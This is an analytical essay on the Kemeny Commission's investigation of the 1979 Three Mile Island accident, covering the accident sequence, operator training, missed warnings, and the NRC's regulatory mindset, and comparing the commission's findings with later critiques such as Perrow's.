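# The Kemeny Commission report on Three Mile Island: its findings on mindset and oversight

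## The accident and the commission that investigated it

Three Mile Island, in the Susquehanna River ten miles southeast of Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had two nuclear reactors by 1979. Early on 28 March 1979, the second reactor lost much of its cooling water and part of its core melted. In its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, still ranks this as the most serious accident in the operating history of US commercial nuclear power. Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter set up the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to find out what had happened and why. The commission delivered its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), to Carter on 30 October. It traced the fundamental problems to people and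 institutions rather than equipment.

### Cooling a pressurized water reactor

The reactor heated water with about 100 tons of uranium, in the form of uranium oxide, held in 36,816 thin rods in its core. Each rod was about twelve feet long and clad in a zirconium alloy. Splitting uranium atoms heated the rods, and pumps drove water past them to carry the heat away. This water ran in a closed circuit separate from the turbine, at a pressure of 2,155 pounds per square inch, which kept it liquid far above its ordinary boiling point. In two steam generators, it flowed down through tubes and heated the cooler water around them. The cooler water, called feedwater, ran in a second circuit, where it boiled, drove the turbine as steam, condensed and returned to the steam generators.

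The accident also involved the pressurizer, a tank joined to the reactor's circuit. It normally held about 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above it, and the operators controlled the pressure of the whole circuit by heating or cooling the tank's contents. A relief valve on top of the tank was designed to let out steam when the pressure climbed too high. If that valve stuck open, the operators could stop the flow by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same line.

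Dropping the control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core stops fission almost at once, but the core keeps heating because the radioactive fragments left by fission continue to decay. Just after a shutdown, this decay heat is about 6 percent of the heat fission had been producing. *Management of the Three Mile Island Unit 2 Accident Corium* (Winston, 2022) gives the reactor's full thermal output as 2,770 megawatts, so 6 percent is more than 160 megawatts.

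If the pressure drops far enough, hot water flashes into steam, which cools the fuel rods less well, and if enough water boils away, the tops of the rods are exposed. At roughly 2,200°F, the cladding begins to react with steam, which damages the rods and produces hydrogen and more heat. At about 5,200°F, the uranium oxide melts. The cladding is the first of three barriers that hold radioactive material in. The second is the steel reactor vessel with its piping, and the third is the containment building, which at this plant had concrete walls four feet thick.

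### The morning of 28 March

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., with the reactor running at 97 percent of full power, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down automatically two seconds later. Water in the reactor's circuit grew hotter and expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped and fission ceased. The pressure then fell, and the relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for the next 2 hours and 22 minutes. Engineers call this a small-break accident, which is a loss of cooling water through a small opening, slow enough that the outcome can depend on the operators.

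Backup feedwater pumps had started at once, but closed valves blocked their lines, and the steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. An operator opened the valves eight minutes into the accident. The commission judged that the delay did not significantly affect the outcome, though it added to the confusion.

The emergency injection system, which automatically pumps water into the reactor at high pressure when cooling water is escaping, came on two minutes into the accident and delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute. Within a few minutes the operators, who believed the circuit was becoming too full, shut down one of the system's pumps and throttled the other. This cut the flow to under 100 gallons a minute, so more water was leaving the circuit than entering it. Steam bubbles began to form in the circuit about five minutes into the accident. In the first 100 minutes some 32,000 gallons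 drained away, over a third of the circuit's capacity, partly through the relief valve and partly through a let-down pipe that the operators were using to lower the level further.

The four large pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake as they drew in steam along with the water. The operators turned off two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. The water level fell below the top of the core. At 6:22 someone closed the block valve, which stopped the leak, but nobody restored emergency injection for almost another hour, and at 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the twelve-foot core may have been uncovered. The commission estimated that parts of it reached 3,500 to 4,000°F or more. The operators resumed a high, steady flow at 8:26, and the commission thought the water did not cover the core again until about 10:30. Winston, drawing on decades of later analysis, puts this at around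 7:30. Shortly before two in the afternoon, hydrogen from the damaged cladding exploded inside the containment building, but the pressure stayed well below what the building was designed to withstand.

The commission found that if the operators had left emergency injection running, the core would not have been damaged, even with the relief valve stuck open.

### Doses, distress and cost

The commission estimated that the accident released only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine, the most feared material, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor's own circuit. Most of the radioactive material that escaped was inert gas. The commission estimated the highest dose to anyone off the site at 70 millirems; the NRC gives the natural background in the area as 100 to 125 millirems a year. The roughly two million people within 50 miles received about 2,000 person-rems in total, or an average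 of one millirem each.

The commission acknowledged that nobody knew the effects of doses of a few rems or less, so every estimate of the resulting cancers was extrapolated from much higher doses. One projection gave an average of 0.7 additional cancer deaths in the whole population. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution with that average, the chance of *k* deaths is e^(−0.7) × 0.7^k / k!, or roughly 50 percent for none, 35 percent for one and 12 percent for two. Some 325,000 of the same people would die of cancer anyway, give or take a thousand. No survey could detect a handful of extra deaths within that variation, so "no detectable effect" partly reflects the limits of statistics. The NRC cites later assessments, including those by Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh, that also found negligible effects on physical health.

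The commission found that the main harm to health was mental stress, which was severe but short-lived. Officials caused much of it. On Friday 30 March, some at the NRC misread a burst of radiation and recommended an immediate evacuation, and Governor Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Over the weekend, other NRC officials wrongly believed that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might soon explode. Distress was highest within five miles of the plant and in families with preschool children. It lasted for months among the plant's workers.

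The cost estimate was $1 billion to $1.86 billion, well over half of it for replacement electricity. It assumed that the owners could repair the reactor and return it to service, which they never did.

### What lay inside the vessel

In October 1979, nobody had seen the core. The commission estimated that the cladding had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods. It had only two analyses of whether the fuel had melted. An NRC study suggested that between zero and a few tons had melted, while scientists at Argonne National Laboratory thought even that much melting was unlikely. The commission warned that the extent of the damage would remain uncertain until someone recovered and examined the core.

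Establishing the extent of the core damage took years. A camera first entered the vessel in 1982 and found a void where the upper core had been. The public learned only in 1985 that uranium fuel had melted. In March 1986 the Los Angeles Times, in *70% of TMI Core Melted in Accident, Scientist Estimates*, reported the view of Donald McPherson of the Department of Energy that as much as 70 percent of the core's material had become liquid. He thought that only 5 to 10 percent of the fuel had got hot enough to melt outright, and that the rest of the liquid material had begun to liquefy at lower temperatures. *Three Mile Island* (Rubin and Beckjord, 1994), a review by two members of the NRC's research office, put the figure at at least 45 percent of the core, or 62 metric tons. It reported that about 19 tons of molten material had run down to the bottom of the vessel, where it heated a patch of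 the steel about a metre across to as much as 1,100°C, but the vessel held. Winston counts 42 of the 177 fuel assemblies left standing with their rods intact.

The damage was far worse than the commission had supposed. Rubin and Beckjord point out that its account of the first 100 minutes, when the operators could still have saved the core, remains sound, while the understanding of what happened inside the vessel afterward has changed drastically. The commission's explanation of the causes therefore still largely holds. The new findings matter more for judging how close the plant came to a worse accident. The commission had treated a large melt as hypothetical. It calculated that the containment building and the rock beneath would very probably hold in most of the radioactivity, but said it could not be certain. It argued that an accident that had left the people in charge working "somewhat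 in the dark" was already too serious to tolerate, whatever else might have happened, so its case for change did not depend on this calculation.

### Twelve members and six months

In *Remarks Announcing Establishment of the President's Commission on the Accident*, Carter (1979) called it essential to learn what caused the accident and to make sure that nothing like it endangered citizens again. His written charge to the commission covered the technical events, the utility's role, the emergency response, the NRC's licensing, inspection and enforcement as applied to this plant, and how well officials had served the public's right to information. The commission was to base its recommendations on its findings.

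The executive order barred full-time employees of the executive branch from membership. Thomas Pigford, the only reactor specialist, chaired the nuclear engineering department at Berkeley and had sat on the federal panel that hears reactor licensing cases. Theodore Taylor, a physicist at Princeton, had spent seven years at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, had worked there as a young man on the Manhattan Project. Bruce Babbitt was governor of Arizona. Russell Peterson, a former governor of Delaware and former research director at DuPont, ran the National Audubon Society. Patrick Haggerty had led Texas Instruments, Lloyd McBride was president of the steelworkers' union, and Harry McPherson, a Washington lawyer, had been counsel to President Johnson. Paul Marks was a professor of medicine, and Cora Marrett was a sociologist. Anne Trunk lived with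 her husband and six children in Middletown, a few miles from the plant. Carolyn Lewis, who taught journalism at Columbia, joined last. The White House notice of her appointment is dated 15 May (American Presidency Project, *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Appointment*, 1979).

Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, recalled that the commission members' opinions ranged from strongly pro-nuclear to strongly anti-nuclear. Most members also had a lot to learn, and in late April Taylor gave his colleagues a lecture entitled "How a Nuclear Reactor Works".

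A full-time staff that grew to more than 60 did most of the investigating. It included engineers, lawyers, physicians and sociologists, many on loan from agencies such as NASA and the Department of Justice. They took more than 150 depositions and reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, and the commission itself held 12 days of public hearings. The staff produced more than 30 reports from this work.

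Instrument records established the physical sequence of the accident, in places to the second. This was partly luck, because Babcock and Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor system, had installed a temporary data recorder during the plant's startup and never removed it. The NRC did not require one. Using such records and computer analyses from the national laboratories, the technical staff could reconstruct pressures and flows with some confidence, and conditions in the core by inference. The commission needed testimony to learn what people in the control room had believed. Congress gave it the power to issue subpoenas and take evidence under oath in late May, and the operators were testifying within days. The testimony did not settle who thought of closing the block valve at 6:22, and the question remains open. Leland Rogers, the Babcock and Wilcox representative at the site, remembered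 asking about the valve on a conference call. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but at another point said that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do.

Memoranda written before the accident are not distorted by hindsight in this way. They show what the companies and the NRC knew and when, so they are better evidence than anyone's recollection for the charge that people had ignored warnings. Hindsight does affect which memoranda are selected, since investigators who know the ending will naturally pick the one in which someone foresaw it. The behavioral studies were narrower. They could measure distress, and they compared workers at Three Mile Island with workers at another plant.

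In a supplemental view, one of the separate statements by members printed with the report, Pigford complained that the deadline left little time to review the staff reports behind the findings, and that some of those reports were still unfinished.

### What the commission left out, and what it concluded

The commission acknowledged that it had investigated only one accident at one plant. It looked closely at Metropolitan Edison (Met Ed), the utility that ran the plant, at Met Ed's parent company, General Public Utilities (GPU), and at their main suppliers. It also studied the NRC in depth, which gave it some idea of the standards that applied everywhere, but it did not examine the industry as a whole. It did not address radioactive waste or weapons proliferation, compare the risks of nuclear power with those of other energy sources, or try to say how safe is safe enough. It also did not rule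 on whether the country, with 72 reactors operating and construction permits issued for another 92, should continue with nuclear power. In its view, the findings did not by themselves require an end to nuclear power, nor were they a recommendation to expand it.

Carter had hoped for recommendations that would prevent any future nuclear accident. The commission did not claim that its proposals would be enough to do that. It concluded overall that preventing accidents as serious as this one would take fundamental changes in "organization, procedures, and practices -- and above all -- in the attitudes" of the NRC and, "to the extent that the institutions we investigated are typical", of the nuclear industry.

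The commission called for changes in the attitudes of the NRC and, to the extent that the institutions it had investigated were typical, of the nuclear industry. It qualified only its conclusion about the industry because it had seen just one utility and a few suppliers, whereas it had questioned the NRC's staff and read the agency's files. By "attitudes", the commissioners meant a settled belief that the plants were already safe enough, which was part of what witnesses kept calling a "mindset". This part of the conclusion is harder to support because they had to infer the belief from what people at the plant, the companies and the NRC had done, written and said under oath.

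## Why the operators cut back the cooling water: evidence from the plant and the companies

The NRC's own inspectors published their report, NUREG-0600, in August 1979, nearly three months before the Kemeny Commission reported. Fourteen inspectors had worked at Three Mile Island and conducted more than 200 interviews. Victor Stello, the head of the NRC's inspection office, presented the report at a public meeting on 2 August, transcribed as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Results of IE Investigation of TMI Incident* (1979). Stello acknowledged failings in the equipment, the analyses and the training, but said that the operators could still have saved the core by following the procedures they already had. Victor Gilinsky, one of the five NRC commissioners, asked him to confirm that this would not have taken any ingenuity. Stello replied that, for example, the operators had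 not followed the procedure for a fall in pressure in the reactor's circuit.

The inspectors had studied only Met Ed's actions. Stello left the designers, the suppliers and the NRC's own reviewers to other inquiries, and his colleague Moseley warned that the report would give an unbalanced impression because investigators look for what went wrong. The report listed 35 possible violations of the plant's license. Stello said that in many of these cases the operators had believed they were acting correctly, and that he would weigh this heavily before deciding on any penalty.

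The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the operators could have saved the core. But it thought that "operator error" did not identify the fundamental causes, because it did not explain why licensed operators had believed they should cut back the cooling water. The Commission looked for those causes in the control room, the operators' training, and information that others had not passed on.

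### What the operators could see

Four men were on duty: shift supervisor William Zewe, foreman Fred Scheimann, and control room operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust. The indicator light for the relief valve led them to believe that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Met Ed had installed the light after the same valve failed open in March 1978, a year before the accident, and it was the only improvement to come out of that incident.

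Other instruments pointed to an open valve. The pipe carrying steam away from it was hot, and one emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and Zewe had seen readings of about 200°F in normal operation. He remembered temperatures of around 230°F that morning and put them down to heat left over from when the valve had first opened, as it was meant to. The recorded temperature reached 285°F. The escaping water was collecting in a drain tank. The rising pressure in the tank would have been a better clue, but its gauges were on the back of the control panel.

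The most misleading instrument, the pressurizer level gauge, was working correctly. Operators used it to judge how much water was in the reactor's circuit, since no gauge measured the level in the reactor vessel. With a valve open at the top of the pressurizer, water surged into the tank from the rest of the circuit, and steam forming elsewhere pushed in more. The level therefore rose while the circuit was emptying. Operators had been trained to keep the circuit from "going solid", or filling completely with water, because without a cushion of steam in the pressurizer, pressure is hard to control and can damage the system. Frederick testified that the rapid rise convinced him that emergency injection was excessive and the circuit would soon be solid.

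The commission did not excuse the crew entirely. It thought they should have realized they were losing coolant from the falling pressure, together with the steady water temperature after injection started. They had both readings, but nothing on the panel combined them. Water boils at about 650°F at the circuit's normal pressure and at about 545°F at 1,000 pounds per square inch, so an operator who compared the temperature with the boiling point at the current pressure could have worked out that the coolant was turning to steam. An instrument could have made this comparison continuously. Instead, the crew had to think of making it while more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to silence the trivial ones. Faust told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind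 and at one point jammed.

Burns and Roe, the engineering firm that designed the control room, recognized during the design that there might be too many alarms, but never solved the problem. It also never systematically tested how well the layout would work in a serious accident. The commission thought the room might be adequate for normal operation, but unanimously agreed that a few fairly cheap changes would have made the accident much easier to manage.

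Stello's argument depended on the written procedures, and here he and the commission disagreed on substance. The commission found that the procedures for a loss of coolant and for running the pressurizer were inadequate and could be read in a way that led operators to do what this crew did. The procedure for a stuck relief valve did not even state that the plant would be losing coolant unless someone closed the block valve. An operator who followed the instruction about falling pressure would have kept the water on, while one who followed what he had learned about a rising pressurizer level would have turned it down. Stello was right that one of the procedures would have saved the core, but to know which one applied, the crew had to understand what was happening in the circuit.

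The operators' superiors did not understand what was happening in the plant either. Later that morning, technicians measured temperatures above 2,000°F at some points in the core, and Gary Miller, the station manager, discounted the readings as unreliable. The commission found that significant delays continued after senior staff took charge, which is evidence against blaming the accident on four tired men on a night shift.

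### Good marks and shallow training

Met Ed's training program met the NRC's standards, and its candidates scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing examinations, but the commission found the training greatly deficient. It prepared operators to run the plant under normal conditions but paid too little attention to serious accidents or to the physics that would have let them reason about an unfamiliar one. Even senior operators lacked the depth of understanding they needed.

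The examination did little to expose this. A candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still get a license, because only the overall mark counted. Met Ed's operators scored well, but the examination did not measure the ability they needed on 28 March. The NRC also set no qualifications for instructors and did not regularly review training programs in depth.

Operators also practiced on a simulator run by Babcock and Wilcox. Before the accident, it could not reproduce the pattern they later saw at Three Mile Island, where the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell. In every case they practiced, including losses of coolant, the level was a fair guide to the amount of water in the circuit, so practice strengthened their habit of relying on it, which misled them during the accident.

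The examination results make it hard to argue that the crew was unusually weak, but they do not prove that another crew would have made the same mistake. The best evidence for that is an earlier case in which another crew did make it.

### Eighteen months of warnings

Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock and Wilcox plants before the accident. The company had not told its customers about these failures or used them in its training to show operators that a stuck-open valve amounts to a small-break accident.

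On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with the same make of reactor. The pressure fell, the level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators cut back emergency injection. After about 20 minutes, someone recognized the problem and closed the block valve. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, so there was little heat to remove, and the core was undamaged. Babcock and Wilcox and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other utilities what operators should do if it happened again.

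The commission's legal staff traced the matter through the files of Babcock and Wilcox. Joseph Kelly, an engineer at the company, wrote to colleagues on 1 November 1977 to suggest that customers needed better guidance on when to leave emergency injection running. The only reply came from a colleague in the department that dealt with operating plants, who said the Davis-Besse crew had responded correctly, given their training. That was an accurate description of the training, and it could have been a reason to change how crews were trained.

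Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote a memorandum about the case on 9 February 1978, 13 months before the accident. He said that if the same thing had happened at full power, it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that the core would have been uncovered and the fuel perhaps damaged. He wanted operators to get clear instructions. The technical objection was that if operators left the pumps on too long, the circuit might fill completely with water and the valves might have to discharge water instead of steam. In August, Donald Hallman, a manager on the customer side, asked Bruce Karrasch, whose group handled questions that cut across departments, to settle the point. No new instruction had gone out by the following March, when the accident happened.

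The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had ordered reactors from Babcock and Wilcox. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer there, did a theoretical analysis of very small breaks and concluded that the level in the pressurizer could rise while the reactor lost water, which might lead operators to turn off injection too early. His analysis reached Babcock and Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's outside advisers on reactor safety. In a January 1978 memorandum, Thomas Novak, a branch chief at the NRC, also pointed out that operators might make this mistake. The agency did not pass that on to the utilities either.

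James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had worked on Davis-Besse, spent months trying to get his superiors to take up his concerns about the plant. He then bypassed them and met two of the NRC's commissioners, Peter Bradford and John Ahearne, on 22 March 1979, six days before the Three Mile Island accident began. Both commissioners attended the August meeting where Stello said that the operators should have followed procedure.

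The commission called what was missing "closure", meaning that a safety concern is carried through to a decision and the people who need to know are told. The people who raised concerns had done their part, often in writing and to someone with authority. But neither Dunn's proposal nor the NRC's memorandum reached a control room. The proposal stalled because nobody decided between Dunn and the engineers worried about going solid, and the memorandum stayed inside the agency.

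These documents show that engineers could foresee the error that damaged the core, and that at least two organizations had the information to prevent it. They are weaker evidence of how often the companies and the NRC dropped safety concerns, because the investigators did not count the other memoranda that predicted trouble that never came. A company that received hundreds of equally urgent warnings might reasonably have been slow to act on this one. But Dunn was asking for a change to operating instructions, which would have cost far less than a change to the plant, and the company could also have settled the matter by rejecting his request and giving reasons.

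The instruction might have saved the core, because the crew at Three Mile Island would probably have followed it. They had ignored the procedure Stello cited in favor of something else they had learned. An instruction that described this exact pattern, a rising water level with falling pressure, and told them to leave the pumps on would have removed that conflict.

### Met Ed and its parent company

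The commission also found that authority was split among the site, Met Ed and GPU. A GPU subsidiary had final responsibility for the plant's design, though it lacked expertise in some areas. It handed the finished plant to Met Ed, which did not have enough knowledge or staff to run and maintain it properly. GPU had recognized early in 1977 that a single organization should be responsible for operations, and an outside audit that spring recommended clearer roles. But the companies did not combine their management until after the accident.

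Day-to-day standards were loose. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Operators who work under dozens of permanent alarms learn to treat them as background, which prepares them poorly for an emergency. They also got used to the leaking valve. One of the plant's procedures required operators to close the block valve when the temperature of the drain pipe reached 130°F, but Met Ed let the plant run with the pipe hotter than that. Zewe made an individual error when he misread the hot pipe on 28 March, but he had learned from the way the company ran the plant that a hot pipe was normal.

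Quality assurance, the system of independent checks on equipment and work, should have caught some of these problems. Met Ed's program met the NRC's requirements, but those requirements covered only components the NRC labeled safety-related, which excluded the relief valve. The commission also found too little review by people outside the chain of command. The valves that blocked the backup feedwater may have been left closed after a test two days earlier, and no later check had found them.

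Governor Babbitt went further than his colleagues, arguing in a supplemental view that not every utility should be allowed to run a reactor. U.S. Congress reprinted his view in *Report of the President's Commission on the Three Mile Island Accident* (1979), the record of a hearing held the day after the report came out. The findings on Met Ed support him in that company's case, but his rule would be hard to apply. Existing standards would not have excluded Met Ed, which had a license, approved training and quality programs, and above-average examination results. Stricter standards might have excluded many other utilities, but the commission could not say how many because it had studied only one closely. If Met Ed was fairly typical, excluding only the worst companies would not have been enough.

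### People, equipment and the plant as a whole

The commission concluded from this evidence that "the fundamental problems are people-related problems and not equipment problems". The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, in *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, replied that human factors engineering, the study of how people and machines work together, does not sharply separate human problems from equipment problems, because some machines place an unrealistic burden on their operators. He added that unsolved problems with pipes and emergency cooling systems should have made the commission more cautious about blaming human error.

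Much of the commission's own evidence supports him. A light that shows a signal instead of a valve's position is equipment, and so is a simulator that cannot show the relevant accident. The commission could count them as problems with people only by attributing them to whoever designed or accepted the equipment. It explained that "people-related" covered the whole system that builds, runs and regulates plants. But on that definition nearly every equipment problem is a people problem, because somebody chose the equipment, and the distinction between the two loses most of its meaning.

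The commission's main argument for the contrast was that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures". That is true, but the same reasoning also supports blaming the equipment. If the relief valve had closed, or if its light had shown that it was open, the same operators with the same training would probably have avoided the accident. Each failure was necessary to the outcome, so this reasoning cannot show which was fundamental.

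Later reviews mostly blamed a mixture of causes. The General Accounting Office (1980), in *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*, compared eight investigations for Congress and found that most blamed a combination of equipment malfunctions, poor design, and inadequate training and procedures. People had attributed Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Chernobyl mainly to operator error, but Meshkati (1991), in *Human Factors in Large-Scale Technological Systems' Accidents*, traced most such accidents to a combination of causes rooted in the neglect of human factors. The commission's claim still holds in a narrower form. Better components alone would not have been enough, because operators with the same training and organizations with the same habits would have faced the next combination of small faults.

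The sociologist Charles Perrow also doubted that better habits would be enough. He had never thought about industrial accidents until he was asked to help with the investigation, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. He wrote a paper for the commission on the organizational side of the accident, then gave his own explanation in *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). He later extended that explanation to other technologies.

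His theory rests on two properties of a plant. The first is interactive complexity: the parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. The second is tight coupling: a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack in which to stop it. Small failures happen all the time in a large plant. If the plant is complex, some will eventually combine in a way nobody expected, and if it is also tightly coupled, the trouble will spread before anyone has understood it. Extra safety devices help with the failures that designers foresee, but they also add parts that can interact. Operators also face conflicting demands, because they need the freedom to improvise on the spot in a complex plant but must follow fixed procedures at once in a tightly coupled one.

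Perrow wrote in *Normal Accidents* that people throughout Met Ed did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but that the more alarming possibility was that an accident was "eventually inevitable" even if they had. The commission also called an accident like Three Mile Island "eventually inevitable", but added the condition "given all the above deficiencies". In its view, correcting the deficiencies would make such an accident less likely, whereas Perrow thought the structure of the plant would remain dangerous even after everyone had reformed.

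Perrow's theory fits Three Mile Island only in part, and the missed warnings explain the accident better than the plant's structure does. The crew met several small faults at once, could not see how they were connected, and acted on a reading that meant the opposite of what they thought. This is interactive complexity much as Perrow described it. But Michelson had already worked out the crucial interaction on paper, and it had occurred at Davis-Besse, so it surprised only people who had not been told about it. The coupling was also looser than the theory suggests. The reactor shut down within seconds, but the operators then had about 100 minutes in which turning up the pumps would have saved the core.

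The next accident may still be one that nobody like Michelson has foreseen. The weakness in Perrow's argument about such accidents is the word "inevitable". *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary that applies his ideas to aviation, objects that complexity and tight coupling do not produce accidents by themselves. Also, any possible accident becomes almost certain over enough years of operation. If each reactor has a chance *p* of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one in *N* reactor-years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches certainty as *N* grows, however small *p* is. If, for illustration, *p* were one in 1,000, the 72 reactors running in 1979 would have had about a 51 percent chance of at least one such accident in ten years. If better training and closure cut *p* to one in 10,000, the chance would fall to about 7 percent. An accident would be "eventually inevitable"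 in both cases, but the public would have good reason to care about the difference.

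## The regulator's mindset: evidence from testimony and licensing practice

The NRC had licensed the plant and its operators and had accepted Met Ed's training program, so any explanation of the operators' mistake had to include the agency. Roger Mattson, who directed its Division of Systems Safety, was one of the witnesses who described the agency's problem to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island as a "mindset", a word he used five times in ten minutes at one public hearing. He explained that the agency's analysts had thought of the operator as "a force for good", so they considered it conservative to leave him out of an analysis. In a conservative analysis, the analyst ignores anything that might help and checks that the plant survives without it. But ignoring the operator is conservative only if he cannot make matters worse. At Three Mile Island the emergency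 injection would have saved the core if the crew had left it alone, so an analysis without operators was optimistic.

The commission used the word "mindset" for four beliefs: that years of operation without harm to the public had proved the plants safe, that safety depended on equipment, that a plant able to survive the largest accidents could survive smaller ones, and that a plant was safe if it met the regulations. Someone could hold any one of these beliefs without the others, and some are much better documented than others.

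### A clean record and a neglected study

Before the accident, nobody had evidence that a commercial reactor had hurt a member of the public, and the commission thought this had turned a belief in safety into a conviction. But the record was too short to reveal much about rare accidents. Pigford put it at 480 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. If the yearly chance of a harmful accident at one reactor is *p*, the chance of none in 480 reactor-years is (1 − *p*)^480, which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 1 in 160. With 72 reactors running, a rate of 1 in 160 would mean a harmful accident about every two years, and the record could not rule that out. In his supplemental view, Pigford still cited the record, fairly, as an achievement of the people the commission was criticizing.

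The NRC had a better guide to accident risks in the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). The AEC had commissioned it from a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The draft came out in 1974, the year the commission gives for the study. The final version followed in October 1975 and included an appendix on comments about the draft, *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (NRC, 1975). Rasmussen's team started with an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and branched at each safety system that might work or fail, allowing for human error. They multiplied the probabilities along each branch to get the chance of that sequence. The study found that in pressurized water reactors, small breaks contributed more to the risk of a melted core than the huge pipe breaks that dominated the NRC's reviews.

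The commission took the study to imply that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within 400 reactor-years, a total the country had already passed. If "expected" means an average of one accident in that time, the chance per reactor-year is 1 in 400, and the chance of at least one in 400 reactor-years is 1 − (1 − 1/400)^400, or 63 percent. The study's own figures give lower chances, depending on what counts as a similar accident. It put the chance of a break between half an inch and two inches across at about 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, which gives a 33 percent chance of at least one in 400 reactor-years. It put the chance of a melted core from any cause at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, which gives a 2 percent chance over the same total. The commission's claim is therefore reasonable for a small leak but not for the ruined core.

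Valves stuck open more often than pipes broke. The nine earlier failures at Babcock and Wilcox plants would average one every 53 reactor-years if spread over the operating time of all American reactors. The rate at those plants was higher, since they accounted for only part of that time. Leaks of this kind were almost routine, and whether one did any damage depended on what the operators did next.

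The NRC had some reason to distrust the study. A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainties, and in January 1979 the agency withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. But Lewis's panel also recommended using the method to decide which accidents deserved attention. Uncertainty about whether a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years or once in 2,000 was no reason to treat small breaks as secondary.

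### Two valves that excused each other

The NRC divided a plant's components into safety-related and non-safety-related. Safety-related components had to meet its design criteria, have backups and be testable, while the others were exempt from most of its requirements. The utility proposed the division and the NRC approved it without precise criteria. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve was classed as non-safety-related because the block valve behind it could stop a leak, and the block valve was classed the same way because the relief valve stood in front of it. Neither valve therefore had to meet the standards that would have justified relying on it.

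This reasoning also relied on an operator to stop the leak, though nobody had checked whether he could. He would know to close the block valve only if he realized that the relief valve was open, and the crew took more than two hours to realize this.

Pigford thought his colleagues had misunderstood the label "safety-related". Analysts were not allowed to assume that an active component without that label would work in an accident, so in principle they had to treat the relief valve and the block valve with more suspicion. The NRC also reviewed unlisted components to see whether it should reclassify them. He was right that, on paper, the plant was protected. If the relief valve stuck open and nobody closed the block valve, emergency injection, which was safety-related, could make up the loss. In Pigford's view, the analysts' real mistake was to ignore poor training and procedures. He also faulted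 the NRC for overlooking components outside the safety system that might trigger it too often, and for paying too little attention to the operators' ability to defeat it.

This diagnosis is more exact than the commission's complaint about "artificial categories". But the label was still a problem, because it gave a utility little regulatory reason to worry about a valve that kept sticking.

The commission also oversimplified the rule on "single-failure" analysis when it said that license applicants did not have to analyze what happens when two components fail independently. Pigford replied that the name was misleading. As he correctly described the rule, an applicant had to assume that any credible component failure started the accident, that the plant lost either all its external or all its internal power, and that the one active component whose failure would do the most harm failed too.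 That is at least three failures, and if one of them caused others, the whole series counted as one.

But these were all failures of equipment or power. Suppose each of two emergency pumps fails independently one time in 100. Both will then fail one time in 10,000, which is why engineers install two. Now suppose operators mistakenly cut back the water one time in 100. They will cut back both pumps, because they are acting on a single belief about the whole circuit. The chance of losing cooling is therefore about 1 in 100, and a third pump would barely change it. The crew at Three Mile Island uncovered the core through this kind of error, and the NRC's rule did not protect against it.

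The preference for large accidents had a similar origin. When a huge cooling pipe breaks, the circuit empties so fast that only automatic equipment can respond, so it makes sense to leave people out of the analysis. A small leak gives operators time to help or do harm. A plant can therefore pass the large-break test and still be vulnerable to a small break, because the test does not involve the operators. Pigford objected to the suggestion that concentrating on large breaks had left the crew unprepared for hydrogen. He argued that an analysis of a break of any size will predict a lot of hydrogen if someone cuts the emergency water as far as this crew did. He was right about the physics, but the NRC's analysts were not assuming that operators would cut the water that far. The commission also found that no office at the NRC specifically studied how people and machines worked together.

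Pigford took some comfort from the equipment's performance, especially that of the containment building, which he thought would have survived even a meltdown. Later examinations of the core strengthened that argument but undercut his other claim, that the accident had shown earlier studies to be too pessimistic about core damage.

### Compliance and unfinished business

Utilities and their suppliers put immense effort into showing that they complied with the NRC's regulations. The commission thought this effort had become a substitute for safety, and that such voluminous regulations could even make plants less safe. Pigford agreed with much of this. He said that technically unreasonable rules and the NRC's reluctance to give companies credit for safety innovations encouraged them merely to comply. His agreement is some evidence for the commission's view, since he disputed so much else in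 its findings on the NRC. Met Ed's record also supports that view, because its training and quality programs both met the requirements.

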